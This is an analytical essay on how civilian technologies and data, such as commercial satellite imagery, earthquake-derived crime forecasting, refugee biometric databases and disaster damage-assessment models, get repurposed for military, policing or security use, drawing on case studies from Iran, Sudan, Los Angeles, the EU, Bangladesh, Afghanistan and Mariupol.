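The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. That day a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. Journalists used satellite images and videos to show that an American Tomahawk missile was probably responsible. President Trump denied American involvement, but a US military investigation later reached the same conclusion as the journalists, according to news reports cited in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

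On 6 March, Planet began holding back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours. Customers had normally received images within hours. Arana (2026), in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, reported on 10 March that the company was lengthening the delay to 14 days and expanding it to cover all of Iran and nearby allied bases. On 4 April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the area voluntarily and indefinitely. Planet agreed and withheld images dating back to about 9 March. It expected the policy to last until the conflict ended, according to Ynetnews' *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* (2026).

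Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to attack allied and NATO personnel and civilians. The danger is plausible, because Iran was firing at bases in the region, and a fresh image can show what a strike missed. But CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, and Iran had its own satellite images. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and doubted an indefinite hold was needed. Lair suspected that a more likely reason for the hold was embarrassment over what the images had revealed.

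The delay mattered most to people checking official accounts. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said that independent images are most important in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, because the two sides are still disputing what happened. In an article from the journalism site Storybench, republished by GIJN, Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat said that researchers could still work with older pictures, but would have to qualify their findings until they could see the damage. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, had used Planet's images to investigate cases including American strikes in Yemen.

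Reporters found ways around part of the restriction. The Washington Post checked satellite images that Iran had published of damage to American bases against older Planet images and lower-resolution ones from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. It identified 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Other journalists bought images from European, Asian and South American companies. A small charity would find the extra cost and work harder to bear than a large newspaper would.

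Less is publicly known about the effect on aid agencies, which use the same kind of images to find blocked roads and damaged hospitals. Planet said it would release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Relief work could qualify, but an agency that used to download images routinely would have to ask permission and wait.

In June 2026 Marshall told investors that people had misunderstood the hold. In remarks reported by Altagrove, he said that Planet's "core customers" still received images of the area immediately, and that the concern was publication that could endanger military operations. Media clients could get images as needed if Planet saw no security problem. The hold was still in place, but it mainly affected people whose work depends on publishing the images.

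American satellite licences let the government order a company to withhold images, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used it, and since 2020 the rules have required any restriction to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. But the government got an indefinite hold on images of a whole region through a voluntary request instead. This is discouraging for the trust-building claim, because the rule limiting government control had little practical effect.

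Planet's dependence on defence customers may have made the request harder to refuse, but the evidence doesn't establish that. An American company with no military contracts would also need a licence and might have agreed. Vantor restricted images of parts of the region too, but told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, although Planet said all providers had received the request. Planet's restriction shows that military priorities can limit humanitarian use of a company's images long after it has begun serving both military and humanitarian users.

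Planet had earlier delayed images of Gaza by 30 days during the war there. In 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government had bought, so an army at war can lose access too. One response is a satellite for aid workers and journalists that Common Space, a non-profit, wants to launch. It still has to raise the money and is looking for a country outside American control from which to run the satellite.

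### Watching Sudan from orbit

Humanitarian analysts had worried about helping attackers well before Planet gave that as a reason. The Satellite Sentinel Project, founded by the actor George Clooney and the activist John Prendergast, began in December 2010, about two weeks before southern Sudan voted on independence. Its founders hoped that watching the border by satellite and publishing the results quickly would deter attacks on civilians and prevent a return to full-scale war. DigitalGlobe, one of Vantor's predecessors, supplied the images, and a team at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative analysed them.

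Raymond, Davies and colleagues (2013) describe in *While We Watched* how they did this work from the project's launch until June 2012. They compared new images with earlier ones of the same village or base and matched the changes to ground reports sorted by time and place. If they saw what looked like a tank, they measured it, compared it with public lists of the weapons each side was thought to own, and wrote only that it was "consistent" with a certain type. They borrowed some of these methods from those used to assess military movements, so this relief project adopted military practice as well as military technology.

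At first the team mostly documented what had already happened. As it gathered more images, it began looking for signs of coming attacks, such as new fortifications or the heavy vehicles that carry tanks. It detected Sudanese forces moving to attack civilian areas in Blue Nile state and collected evidence of apparent mass graves in Kadugli while the killings were reportedly continuing. It also tried to warn people in danger by releasing reports at about seven in the morning, East African time.

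This speed created a risk, because the warring parties could read the reports too. An image used to warn villagers about approaching troops also shows the other side where those troops are, and may show an attacker where the villagers have gone. Raymond and colleagues say the shift towards prediction forced them to weigh such unintended consequences, which was especially hard with fresh images that media organisations could spread worldwide.

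They found no evidence that the project had changed how governments or armed groups behaved. Many people saw it as biased against Sudan's government, partly because its founders openly campaigned against that government. Powerful countries also had better satellites and secret intelligence of their own, so they may not have lacked information. The team did produce a record of alleged atrocities that the International Criminal Court and UN agencies cited.

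The worry in Sudan supports Planet's general reason for delaying images, but the Harvard team was concerned with vulnerable civilians, while Planet spoke of protecting allied and NATO personnel as well as civilians. Nathaniel Raymond, lead author on the Sudan study and later director of Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that limits like Planet's were "business as usual" and that the only difference in 2026 was that the public knew about them.

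### Rival states that share disaster images

The International Charter on Space and Major Disasters is the best evidence from satellites for the trust-building claim. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency proposed it in 1999, and it began operating in November 2000. Its 17 members now include American, Chinese, Russian, Indian and Japanese agencies.

When a disaster strikes, an authorised body, usually a national disaster agency, contacts a duty officer, on call around the clock. The officer works out which members' satellites can photograph the area soonest and asks for images. Specialists then turn these into maps of flooding or damage, and the country pays nothing. Members have responded to more than 900 such requests. Since 2012, disaster agencies in countries outside the Charter have also been able to apply for the right to submit requests directly.

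Functionalism would predict this growth in members and in countries that benefit. The cooperation has also survived serious conflicts. Russia's space agency stayed in the Charter after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, even though ESA ended its joint Mars mission with Russia that year.

But the Mars decision also shows how little the trust spread. China's space agency joined the Charter in 2007, and four years later the US Congress barred NASA from working directly with Chinese government bodies without special approval. The Charter did not lead its members to agree on limits to military satellites, and they don't use it for wars. Excluding wars has probably helped the Charter last, because members never have to decide whether to share images of one another's battlefields.

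Sharing flood images demands little of a space agency and reveals almost nothing about what its government would do in a war. Kydd's theory of reassurance would therefore predict reliable cooperation on disasters and little change in mutual suspicion, which is roughly what happened. In May 2026, while Chinese and American agencies were still fellow members, the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images to Iran.

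### Europe's civilian programmes open to defence

ESA's founding convention, signed in 1975, limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes". Its member states have long accepted that this allows some security work, but for decades the agency was known mainly for science, weather and environmental satellites. In November 2025, at a meeting in Bremen, the member states approved European Resilience from Space, a programme for both military and civilian users. They pledged about €1.2 billion to it, roughly 5% of their €22 billion total commitment to ESA. The programme includes satellite images, navigation and secure communications, and one of its aims is to give governments images of the same place much more often.

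Function creep describes this step poorly, because the change was public and the member states voted for it. Normalisation may have played a part, since the members had spent decades building satellites together and trusted ESA to manage the work. The war in Ukraine and doubts about American support are more direct explanations. After the United States cut off Ukraine's access to satellite images in 2025, American companies saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites, according to CJR.

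Copernicus, which relies on satellites that ESA develops, was originally called Global Monitoring for Environment and Security, though it is now known mainly for its environmental work. Since the mid-2010s it has had a security service that supports border surveillance by Frontex and the work of the EU's Satellite Centre, which also supplies images for military missions. The civilian programme did extend gradually into security, but its founders had included security from the beginning.

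A purpose limit would be difficult to apply to the main Copernicus images, because anyone, including armed forces, can download them for free. The main limit on their military value is their resolution, which is about 10 metres at best for ordinary camera images. The European Commission wants to add a separate service for governments, with sharper images and restricted access. Keeping that service separate could allow Copernicus to stay open in wartime, as it did in 2026, when reporters used its images to document destroyed towns in southern Lebanon and a suspected oil spill near Iran's Kharg Island.

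## Predictive analytics: from earthquakes and refugee registration to policing and security

A forecasting system consists of a method and data, and either can be reused for a new purpose without the other. A police force can apply an equation that seismologists published to its own crime reports. It can also use its existing matching software to search fingerprints that an asylum office collected. A law can control who opens a database, but it is hard to stop people from reusing a published equation.

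### How a model of aftershocks came to predict burglary

An earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while. Seismologists forecast these aftershocks, which helps rescuers and residents judge the risk of entering damaged buildings. Many use a self-exciting point process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events. That rate is a background rate plus a contribution from each past event, which fades with time and distance:

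*λ*(*t*, *x*, *y*) = *μ*(*x*, *y*) + Σ *g*(*t* − *tᵢ*, *x* − *xᵢ*, *y* − *yᵢ*)

Here *λ* is the expected rate at time *t* and map position (*x*, *y*), and *μ* is the background rate at that position. The sum covers all earlier events, and *g* is the contribution of event *i*, which happened at time *tᵢ* and position (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*).

Burglaries cluster too, because burglars often return to a house or street they know. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), Mohler, Short and colleagues fitted the model to 5,376 burglaries reported in part of Los Angeles in 2004 and 2005. They estimated that earlier burglaries had triggered about 13% of these, and nearly two-thirds of the triggered burglaries were at the same house. They also compared the model's daily forecasts for 2005 with a map based only on recent burglaries. When each method could flag a tenth of the area, 660 of 2,627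 burglaries happened in the places flagged by the model and 547 in those flagged by the map.

The version that police later tried divides a city into boxes 150 metres across, and counts a past crime only in the box where it happened:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω* exp(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

The symbol *θ* is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers directly, and *ω* sets how quickly the effect fades. In an invented example, a box has a background rate *μ* of 0.02 burglaries a day, or one every 50 days. If *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.1, follow-ups come ten days later on average. If burglars struck two days ago and ten days ago, the more recent burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1 × exp(−0.2), or about 0.016, and the earlier one adds 0.2 × 0.1 × exp(−1), or about 0.007. The expected rate is then about 0.044 a day, more than twice the background rate, but the chance of a burglary that day is only about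 4%. After another 30 quiet days the rate drops to 0.021. The software ranks every box by its expected rate and shows police the top 20.

Crime prediction borrowed only an idea from earthquake forecasting. The police needed no data, software or permission from seismologists, so neither export controls nor purpose limitation would have made a difference. Large American police departments already mapped crime hotspots, so they didn't need earthquake forecasts to get used to the practice.

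### The Los Angeles field trial

George Mohler, a mathematician, and Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist, co-founded the company PredPol to sell crime forecasts to police. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested the method in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*. In three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), a crime analyst and the algorithm each chose boxes on a map for officers to patrol the coming day, and a random draw decided which set the officers would get. The two maps looked the same, and officers and commanders did not know there was a difference. Officers were asked only to spend their spare time in the boxes. The trial covered 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013, 249 with the algorithm's boxes and 261 with the analysts'.

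The algorithm predicted where crimes would happen better than the analysts did. On days when its forecasts were used, 4.2% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles happened inside the boxes it chose, compared with 2.2% for the analysts. Both figures are low partly because the boxes covered only about 0.4% to 1.3% of each division. In separate tests in Kent, England, where police did not act on the forecasts, the algorithm correctly predicted 9.8% of crimes in one division and 6.8% in another, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst.

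The evidence that the forecasts reduced crime is weaker. Crime was lower on days when officers spent more time in the algorithm's boxes, and Mohler and colleagues estimated that average patrols prevented 4.3 crimes a week in each division, a 7.4% reduction compared with no patrols in the boxes, not with the analysts' maps. The random draw decided which map officers used but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers may have less spare time on days with more crime, which would produce the same pattern even if the patrols had no effect. The estimated effect was statistically significant for the algorithm and not for the analysts, but the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error. Five of the study's seven authors held stock in PredPol.

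The aftershock part of the model seems to have changed the forecasts little from day to day. In one division, 97% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there after 30 days. Most forecasts were therefore for places with a long record of reported crime.

### Audits of the commercial product

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had sent to 38 American law enforcement agencies. The software was more likely to predict crime in neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents and fewer White ones. Some neighbourhoods had more than 11,000 predictions, while others went years without one. The company replied that its software reflected reported crime and used no data on race. But people in different groups report crimes at different rates, and PredPol's founders had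 acknowledged in 2018 that such forecasts can create a feedback loop in which more patrols lead to more arrests and then to more predictions.

PredPol advised against predicting drug crimes, since police have a lot of discretion over where they look for them. The Markup (2021) describes an earlier study in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the published algorithm on drug crime data from Oakland, California. It would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys showed similar drug use across racial groups. Four of PredPol's customers predicted drug crimes anyway, and the company's chief executive said that was up to them. This is a small case of function creep, which happened because PredPol did not enforce its informal usage policy.

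A later audit, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crime reports from 2018. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the right type in the right box and shift. This figure is not directly comparable to the 4.2% from the Los Angeles trial, which is the share of crimes that fell inside a box, while the audit's is the share of boxes in which a crime happened. In Los Angeles 81 crimes fell inside roughly 9,000 boxes, so the trial would have scored below 1% by the audit's measure. To judge whether the Plainfield forecasts had any value, we would need to know how often randomly chosen boxes would have matched.

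The audit is stronger evidence about how much the police used the software. Plainfield's officers visited only 129 of the predicted locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. A police captain doubted that the department had used the software much, if at all, and the department eventually got rid of it.

Los Angeles also dropped PredPol. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* reports that in 2019 the LAPD's inspector general found the department's data inadequate for measuring the effect of its programmes on crime. The police chief ended the contract in April 2020, and BuzzFeed News reported that he cited the financial strain of the pandemic, not activists' objections. The company, by then called Geolitica, announced no successor of its own and was due to close at the end of 2023.

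Several police departments gave up crime forecasts after years of use, with little explanation. This suggests that use had not made the forecasts normal, since commanders would then have had to justify going without them. Using a product for years can also show officers that it isn't worth its price.

### Army money for the same research

The American armed forces were paying for related research before the police tried the forecasts, so this history is more than a harmless earthquake model slowly turning into a tool of force. Truthout's *From Fallujah to the San Fernando Valley* reports that Brantingham and the mathematician Andrea Bertozzi obtained an Army grant in 2006 for statistical work related to counterterrorism. The article presents predictive policing as a product of military research on insurgents.

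The researchers' own reports support part of that account. In *Dynamic Models of Insurgent Activity*, the final report on another Army grant, Bertozzi, Brantingham and Mohler (2014) listed the 2011 burglary paper among the work the Army had supported. They wrote that models from their earlier papers were in use in more than 30 cities, and that the project had extended ideas from domestic crime to insurgents abroad. That grant began in September 2010, six months before the burglary paper appeared, so the work had probably already begun. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, also funded the burglary study, and UCLA credits the foundation with supporting the group's wider work with the LAPD.

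In *Self-Exciting Point Process Models of Civilian Deaths in Iraq*, Lewis, Mohler and colleagues explain that their analysis follows the earlier one of burglaries in Los Angeles. They used 15,977 events recorded between 2003 and 2007 by Iraq Body Count, an organisation that documents civilian deaths. Army-funded research on insurgency thus used records made to document harm to civilians.

The model first had to be changed because it assumed a steady background rate, while political decisions and troop numbers kept altering the level of violence in Iraq. With a constant background rate, 94% of events in Karkh, a district of Baghdad, appeared to be reactions to earlier ones. When Lewis and colleagues let the rate vary, the share fell to 36%.

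The equation had a civilian use first, but the Army was interested before any police department had become used to the forecasts, which counts against normalisation as the explanation for the military work. Forecasting attacks for an army would be intelligence, the second degree of military use. However, Bertozzi and colleagues described their work on insurgents as basic research, and it doesn't show that soldiers ever used the forecasts.

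### Eurodac: from asylum claims to police searches

Data can be put to a new purpose even when the method stays the same. Eurodac, the European Union's database of fingerprints from asylum seekers and some other migrants, began operating in January 2003. Governments used it to tell whether someone had already applied for asylum in another member state, which might then be responsible for the claim. This administrative purpose served governments more than refugees, so it was less benign than that of a food-aid register.

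Police could not search Eurodac at first. In 2007 EU interior ministers asked the European Commission to propose a way to give police access. The Commission did so in 2009, dropped police access from a new draft in 2010 and restored it in 2012. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that the Commission had not shown that police needed the data. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, warned that police access could stigmatise asylum seekers. The European Parliament and the member states passed the law in 2013 anyway.

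| Rules applying from | Whose data | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | Fingerprints of asylum applicants and some irregular migrants aged 14 or over | Asylum and migration authorities |
| July 2015 | Largely the same groups | Also police and Europol, the EU's police agency, for terrorism and other serious crimes |
| June 2026 | Children from the age of six, and more groups of migrants, with facial images, names and copies of identity documents | Police can also search by name and other personal details, and the stated purposes include controlling irregular migration |

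Under the 2013 law, police must first search certain other databases and have reasonable grounds to think that Eurodac will help with a specific case. In the early years, national police and Europol made only hundreds of searches a year, while governments sent more than a million sets of fingerprints in 2016 alone. The conditions may have kept the number of searches down, or the data may have been less useful to police than ministers had expected. The EU still widened access in the 2024 regulation, which applies from June 2026.

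Lawmakers debated police access for years and voted on it, so it does not meet Koops's definition, which requires the change to creep in unnoticed. The original limit kept police out for about eight years after ministers had asked for access. It ended once governments agreed on a new law, which they had a reason to want because millions of usable records existed. This resembles Volokh's lowered-cost mechanism.

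### Rohingya refugees and the government they fled

More than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh after Myanmar's army attacked them in August 2017. In 2018, UNHCR and Bangladesh's government jointly began registering them. Refugees gave fingerprints and other personal details, and received a card they used to get aid.

Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that Bangladesh had passed data on at least 830,000 refugees to Myanmar's government, which was to decide who could return. All but one of the 24 refugees it interviewed about registration said that UNHCR staff had told them they needed a registration card to get aid and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. UNHCR disputed this, saying that staff had asked refugees for permission to share the data and had told them they could get a card even if they refused.

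Nobody disputes that the data reached Myanmar's government, whose army the refugees had fled. Some refugees told Human Rights Watch that they had hidden in other camps in 2018 after learning that their names were on a list for return. This harm is documented, although no mass return followed. The greater fear was that Myanmar would use the records to force people back or to persecute them after they returned. This became more worrying when the army seized power in February 2021, but Human Rights Watch did not document such a use of the data.

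The case shows that a purpose can be too broad to offer much protection. UNHCR could describe both aid and voluntary return as help for refugees, but a refugee might accept aid and be terrified of return. A limit on who could receive the data would have protected refugees better than a general limit to humanitarian purposes.

### Biometric records left in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of ministries, databases and some American devices for scanning irises and fingerprints. Most of the records that worried people came from the military or government, though commentators sometimes describe the episode as the capture of an aid system. American forces had used the scanners to look for insurgents and to check Afghans who worked with them. The Afghan security forces had a personnel and payroll system of about half a million records, intended partly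 to stop commanders from collecting pay for soldiers who did not exist. *MIT Technology Review* reported that each record had at least 40 fields, some with details about relatives.

The exposure of the data is documented. In 2022, German security researchers bought a used American scanner online for $68 and found data on 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq. Human Rights Watch has also published accounts of Taliban officials scanning people's fingerprints or irises.

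People most feared that the Taliban would use the biometric records to find and kill former soldiers and officials. The United Nations documented 218 extrajudicial killings of such people between August 2021 and June 2023. These killings show that the danger was real, but not that the killers used the records to find their victims. The Taliban also had informers and paper files, and in a small town neighbours usually know who served in the army.

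A humanitarian system in the region had collected much less. In 2002 UNHCR began scanning the irises of Afghan refugees returning from Pakistan, to stop people from claiming the travel grant twice. The system stored a code for each iris without a name, because it only had to check whether that iris had appeared before. Such a database would be of little help in compiling a list of enemies, though someone with a scanner could still use it to learn that a person had returned as a refugee.

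### Purpose limitation in practice

EU data protection law requires an organisation to state a specific purpose when it collects personal data, and not to use the data later in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. Before putting the data to a new use, the organisation must consider how closely the purposes are related, what the people concerned would reasonably expect, and how the new use could affect them. An incompatible use is allowed if those people consent, or if a law permits it and is necessary and proportionate to protect a public interest such as security. The rule therefore restrains officials and companies more than it restrains legislators, as the history of Eurodac shows.

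Germany's legal limits on the use of motorway toll data held. Lorries have paid by distance since 2005, which produces detailed records of their movements that would be useful to logistics planners and police. The toll law allows only toll-related uses and forbids the authorities to hand over or seize the data under other laws. Wolfgang Schäuble, then interior minister, soon called for police access to investigate serious crimes, but parliament kept the ban. The explicit ban on seizure probably mattered, because prosecutors couldn't get around it by citing general powers to collect evidence.

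Singapore had no such ban when ministers promised in 2020 that the government would use data from its Covid-19 contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, only to trace contacts. In January 2021 the government told parliament that police could obtain the data under the general law on criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. After public anger, parliament passed a law that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. The law narrowed the police's existing powers, but it also formally approved a use that ministers had ruled out.

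These cases involve a government that still follows its own laws. No purpose limit would have bound the Taliban, and UNHCR could do little about the data once Bangladesh's government had its own copy. In situations like these, collecting less data is a better safeguard than a rule about later use. The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a policy in 2019 that lets people receiving aid keep their biometric data on a card they hold, rather than in a central database. This leaves no central database for a later government to seize, although that government could still take cards from people one at a time.

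### Forecasts that stayed with relief

Many forecasts never lead to policing or military work. In anticipatory action, an aid agency agrees to release money when a forecast passes a threshold, so that people get help before a disaster instead of weeks after it. The agency decides on the threshold, the amount and the recipients beforehand, which leaves little to dispute when the warning comes.

Bangladesh used such a system in July 2020. When forecasts showed severe flooding was likely along the Jamuna river, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households, mostly before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues later compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money. The households that received it were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The agency did not choose the recipients at random, so other differences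 between the groups may explain part of the gap.

A forecast of a river's height contains no personal data, and armies have long had their own weather and river forecasts, so they would gain little from the forecasts in such a scheme. The list of recipients is more sensitive because it links names to phone numbers and payment accounts. An agency could share its flood model freely and still delete the list once payments are complete.

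Forecasts about people are closer to security work than forecasts about natural hazards. In *Humanitarian AI revisited*, Spencer (2024) counts flood prediction among the promising uses of AI in aid, but regards predicting the movements of people in a crisis as more complex and arguably riskier. Even without identifying anyone, an estimate that 10,000 people will reach a border next week could help an aid agency decide where to put tents and water, or help a border force decide where to send patrols.

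Many of the humanitarian experts Spencer interviewed in 2021 were wary of AI, but by 2024 she saw that caution giving way to a more neutral view of the risks. She links the new interest in AI to the release of ChatGPT and the commercial boom that followed. Aid workers seem to have been getting used to AI for the same reasons as everyone else, including the armed forces.

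## Controlled tests of model reuse and of opinion

Histories of companies and databases rarely show what would have happened without the harmless first use. Controlled tests address narrower questions but include a comparison. Researchers have studied whether software trained on data from natural disasters can also grade damage from war, whether people who are used to AI object less to AI weapons, and whether agreeing to a small request makes someone more likely to agree to a bigger one.

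### A dataset of damaged buildings

The standard dataset for building damage assessment is xBD, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit helped create for disaster relief. In *xBD*, Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019) describe 850,736 building annotations over 45,362 square kilometres, from 19 disasters that include hurricanes, wildfires, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. Annotators outlined each building in a satellite image from before the disaster, laid the outline over an image taken afterwards, and graded the damage from 0 (none) to 3 (destroyed). Experts checked random samples and found that 2–3% of the grades were wrong. The buildings listed by grade, including those nobody could classify, add up to 425,368, exactly half the number of annotations, so the larger figure seems to count each building twice, once in each image.

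The data was meant for disaster relief, but military bodies took part from the start and so were already familiar with it. The California Air National Guard advised on the damage scale and checked grades, and the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency helped to release images of eight of the disasters.

About three-quarters of the graded buildings had no damage. A program that always answered "no damage" would therefore be right about 75% of the time and find nothing. Researchers in this field usually report the F1 score instead, which combines precision, the share of a program's alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of damaged buildings that it finds:

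F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of correct alarms, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of damaged buildings missed. Suppose a town has 100 buildings, 10 of them destroyed. A program marks 8 as destroyed and is right about 6. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.6. Its F1 score is 12 / (12 + 2 + 4), or about 0.67. A program that marked nothing would be right about 90 of the 100 buildings but have an F1 score of 0.

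The first model that Gupta and colleagues trained on xBD was right 73% of the time when it classified a building as having major damage, but it found only about 5 in every 1,000 buildings with major damage. This very poor recall kept its F1 score for that grade below 0.01, despite the good precision. Its overall weighted F1 score was 0.27, though Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that the xBD paper does not explain the weighting.

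That model was meant as a baseline for others to improve on. The Defense Innovation Unit used xBD for a public contest, xView2, which drew more than 2,000 entries. The winner published the trained networks, so anyone could try them on a different kind of damage.

### War damage in Mariupol

Risso, Goffi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones*, tried them on Mariupol, the Ukrainian port that Russian forces besieged in 2022. They used two satellite images of the worst-hit 16 square kilometres, taken in July 2021 and August 2022 at half a metre per pixel. The images contained 6,310 buildings with damage grades. UNITAR, the United Nations' training and research institute, supplied 2,405 of the grades, and civil engineers assigned the rest by eye.

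The researchers first ran the contest winner's four networks without modification. They then retrained each network on three quarters of the area and tested it on the remaining quarter, repeating this until they had tested it on every quarter. In one version of the task, the networks classified buildings as having no damage, moderate damage, or severe damage or destruction. In the other, they only separated damaged buildings from undamaged ones. The table gives the F1 scores.

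| Network | Three grades, disaster training only | Three grades, retrained on Mariupol | Two grades, disaster training only | Two grades, retrained on Mariupol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 38% | 59% | 56% | 66% |
| SEResNeXt | 47% | 46% | 60% | 69% |
| SENet | 43% | 42% | 57% | 54% |
| DualPathNet | 39% | 55% | 56% | 59% |
| All four combined | 44% | 58% | 65% | 67% |

The networks that were not retrained did better than guessing, which Risso and colleagues put at 33% for three grades and 50% for two. They recognised undamaged buildings about as well as the retrained networks did, since an intact roof looks much the same in a war as after a storm. Moderate damage was harder, with the networks that were not retrained scoring 31% to 42% and the retrained ones 67% to 73%. Retraining did not help the largest network, SENet, probably because one city provided too few examples for a network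 that large.

These results show that reuse is feasible, but not that the disaster data mattered much. Risso and colleagues also trained the ResNet on Mariupol without first training it on xBD. It scored 56% with three grades and 65% with two, compared with 59% and 66% for the version trained on xBD first. With several thousand labelled buildings from the war available, xBD added three points and one point respectively. An army with its own analysts and images could label that many buildings itself. xBD would be more useful to a force that had no labels and needed a rough map immediately.

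The comparison does not measure what the disaster work contributed to the design of the networks, because even the one without disaster training used the design of a contest entry. The contest may therefore have saved its users some engineering. But the basic design, called U-Net, came from medical imaging, which is not usually considered a first step toward military use.

The Mariupol test was also easier than a real assessment. The researchers supplied building outlines from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, so the networks did not have to find the buildings. The retrained networks were trained on buildings from the same city and the same pair of images as the test buildings. Cioppa and colleagues warn that tests within one area tend to overstate how well a model will work elsewhere. The second image shows the result of months of fighting, whereas a commander who asks for battle damage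 assessment usually wants to know what one strike did to one target.

The study was a civilian project. The European Space Agency funded it through a programme on humanitarian crises, and one author worked for the Italian Red Cross. Aid agencies need to know which districts of a shelled city still have roofs, and human rights investigators need records of what was destroyed and when. Banning damage models from war zones to keep them away from armies would also take them away from aid agencies and investigators.

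### A Pentagon review of the same research

In 2022 someone in or around the US defence establishment asked the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, a research service of the US Department of Defense, what had been done with satellite images. The person wanted to develop tools for automated battle damage assessment. The reply, Knight's *Machine Learning (ML) to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (2022), covers xBD, the xView2 contest and other research on hurricanes and earthquakes. It includes this work because some of the techniques "may be translated to detecting battle damage".

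That is a direct but weak link from relief research to battle damage assessment, which counts as the third degree of military use. The service limits such free inquiries to four hours of research, and the reply is a short list of publications, without the name of the person who asked or any indication of whether anyone built a tool.

In the study that Knight found most promising, researchers in Spain trained a network on images of Syrian cities to recognise rubble and bomb craters from heavy weapons. The study did not depend on disaster data, so an army could start from this work without using images of hurricane damage. The network was good at ranking destroyed places above intact ones, but its average precision was only a little over 0.42 when destroyed buildings were as rare as they are in reality. Many of its alarms would therefore have been false.

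Knight notes that the shortage of data on war damage holds back journalists, relief workers, human rights monitors and people assessing battle damage. Better data would help all of them. A rule on who may use the results could give access to some of these groups and not others, which a technical limit on the model could not do.

There is little public evidence of how often anyone uses such models. According to Knight, leading xView2 entries helped in the California wildfires of 2020. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) counts only two formally documented uses of satellite damage models in disasters, one of them after a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi. Cioppa and colleagues report that experts still make most of the European Union's emergency damage maps by looking at the images. Since even relief agencies leave so few records, the lack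 of a public record of military use is little help in judging whether an army has fielded one of these models, and it certainly isn't evidence that one has.

### New disasters and single strikes

Software has improved much on xBD since 2019, but the gains do not carry over reliably to new places. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) tested xBD-trained models on two disasters they had not seen. The basic model found buildings with an F1 score of 89% for Hurricane Ida and 84% for an earthquake in Turkey, but its score for grading the damage was 20% for the hurricane and 0.02% for the earthquake.

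The second figure overstates the failure. The grading score is a harmonic mean of the scores for the four grades, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. In the Turkish test, the model scored 97% on undamaged buildings, 18% on destroyed ones and zero on minor damage. Still, a map that missed or misplaced most of the destruction would be of little use to a rescue team or to an officer deciding whether to strike again.

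*HASTE* (2026), a paper on a platform for rapid damage mapping, explains that models with high scores on xBD need a matching image from before the event and conditions like those in their training data, and that responders in live emergencies often have neither. It also cites an independent check which found that a model used for the Turkish earthquake rarely raised false alarms about health facilities but missed many damaged ones. An army planning a strike would have one advantage over relief workers, because it chooses the place and can photograph it beforehand.

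*Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that would give military users more trouble. It covers nine current models, tested on xBD with the building outlines provided. All nine did well overall, with average F1 scores across the four damage grades of 0.79 to 0.82, but they missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones.

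To find out why, Guo and colleagues cut buildings out of the images and pasted them into other neighbourhoods, leaving the buildings' own pixels unchanged. They left out floods, where the water around a building is part of the definition of damage. The models they tested called intact buildings damaged 73–87% of the time when they were moved to a devastated street, but called damaged buildings damaged only 11–23% of the time when they were moved to an intact one. The models relied on the street as much as the building, which works after a hurricane because damage usually comes in clusters.

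Guo and colleagues point out that a missile or artillery shell often damages one building in an otherwise intact street. An officer checking a precise strike would care about this case, but it is rare in xBD, where only 704 of the 53,850 test buildings fit it. Training on disaster data therefore left the models better suited to relief than to targeting. This gives some protection against casual reuse, but nobody designed it as a safeguard and it may not last.

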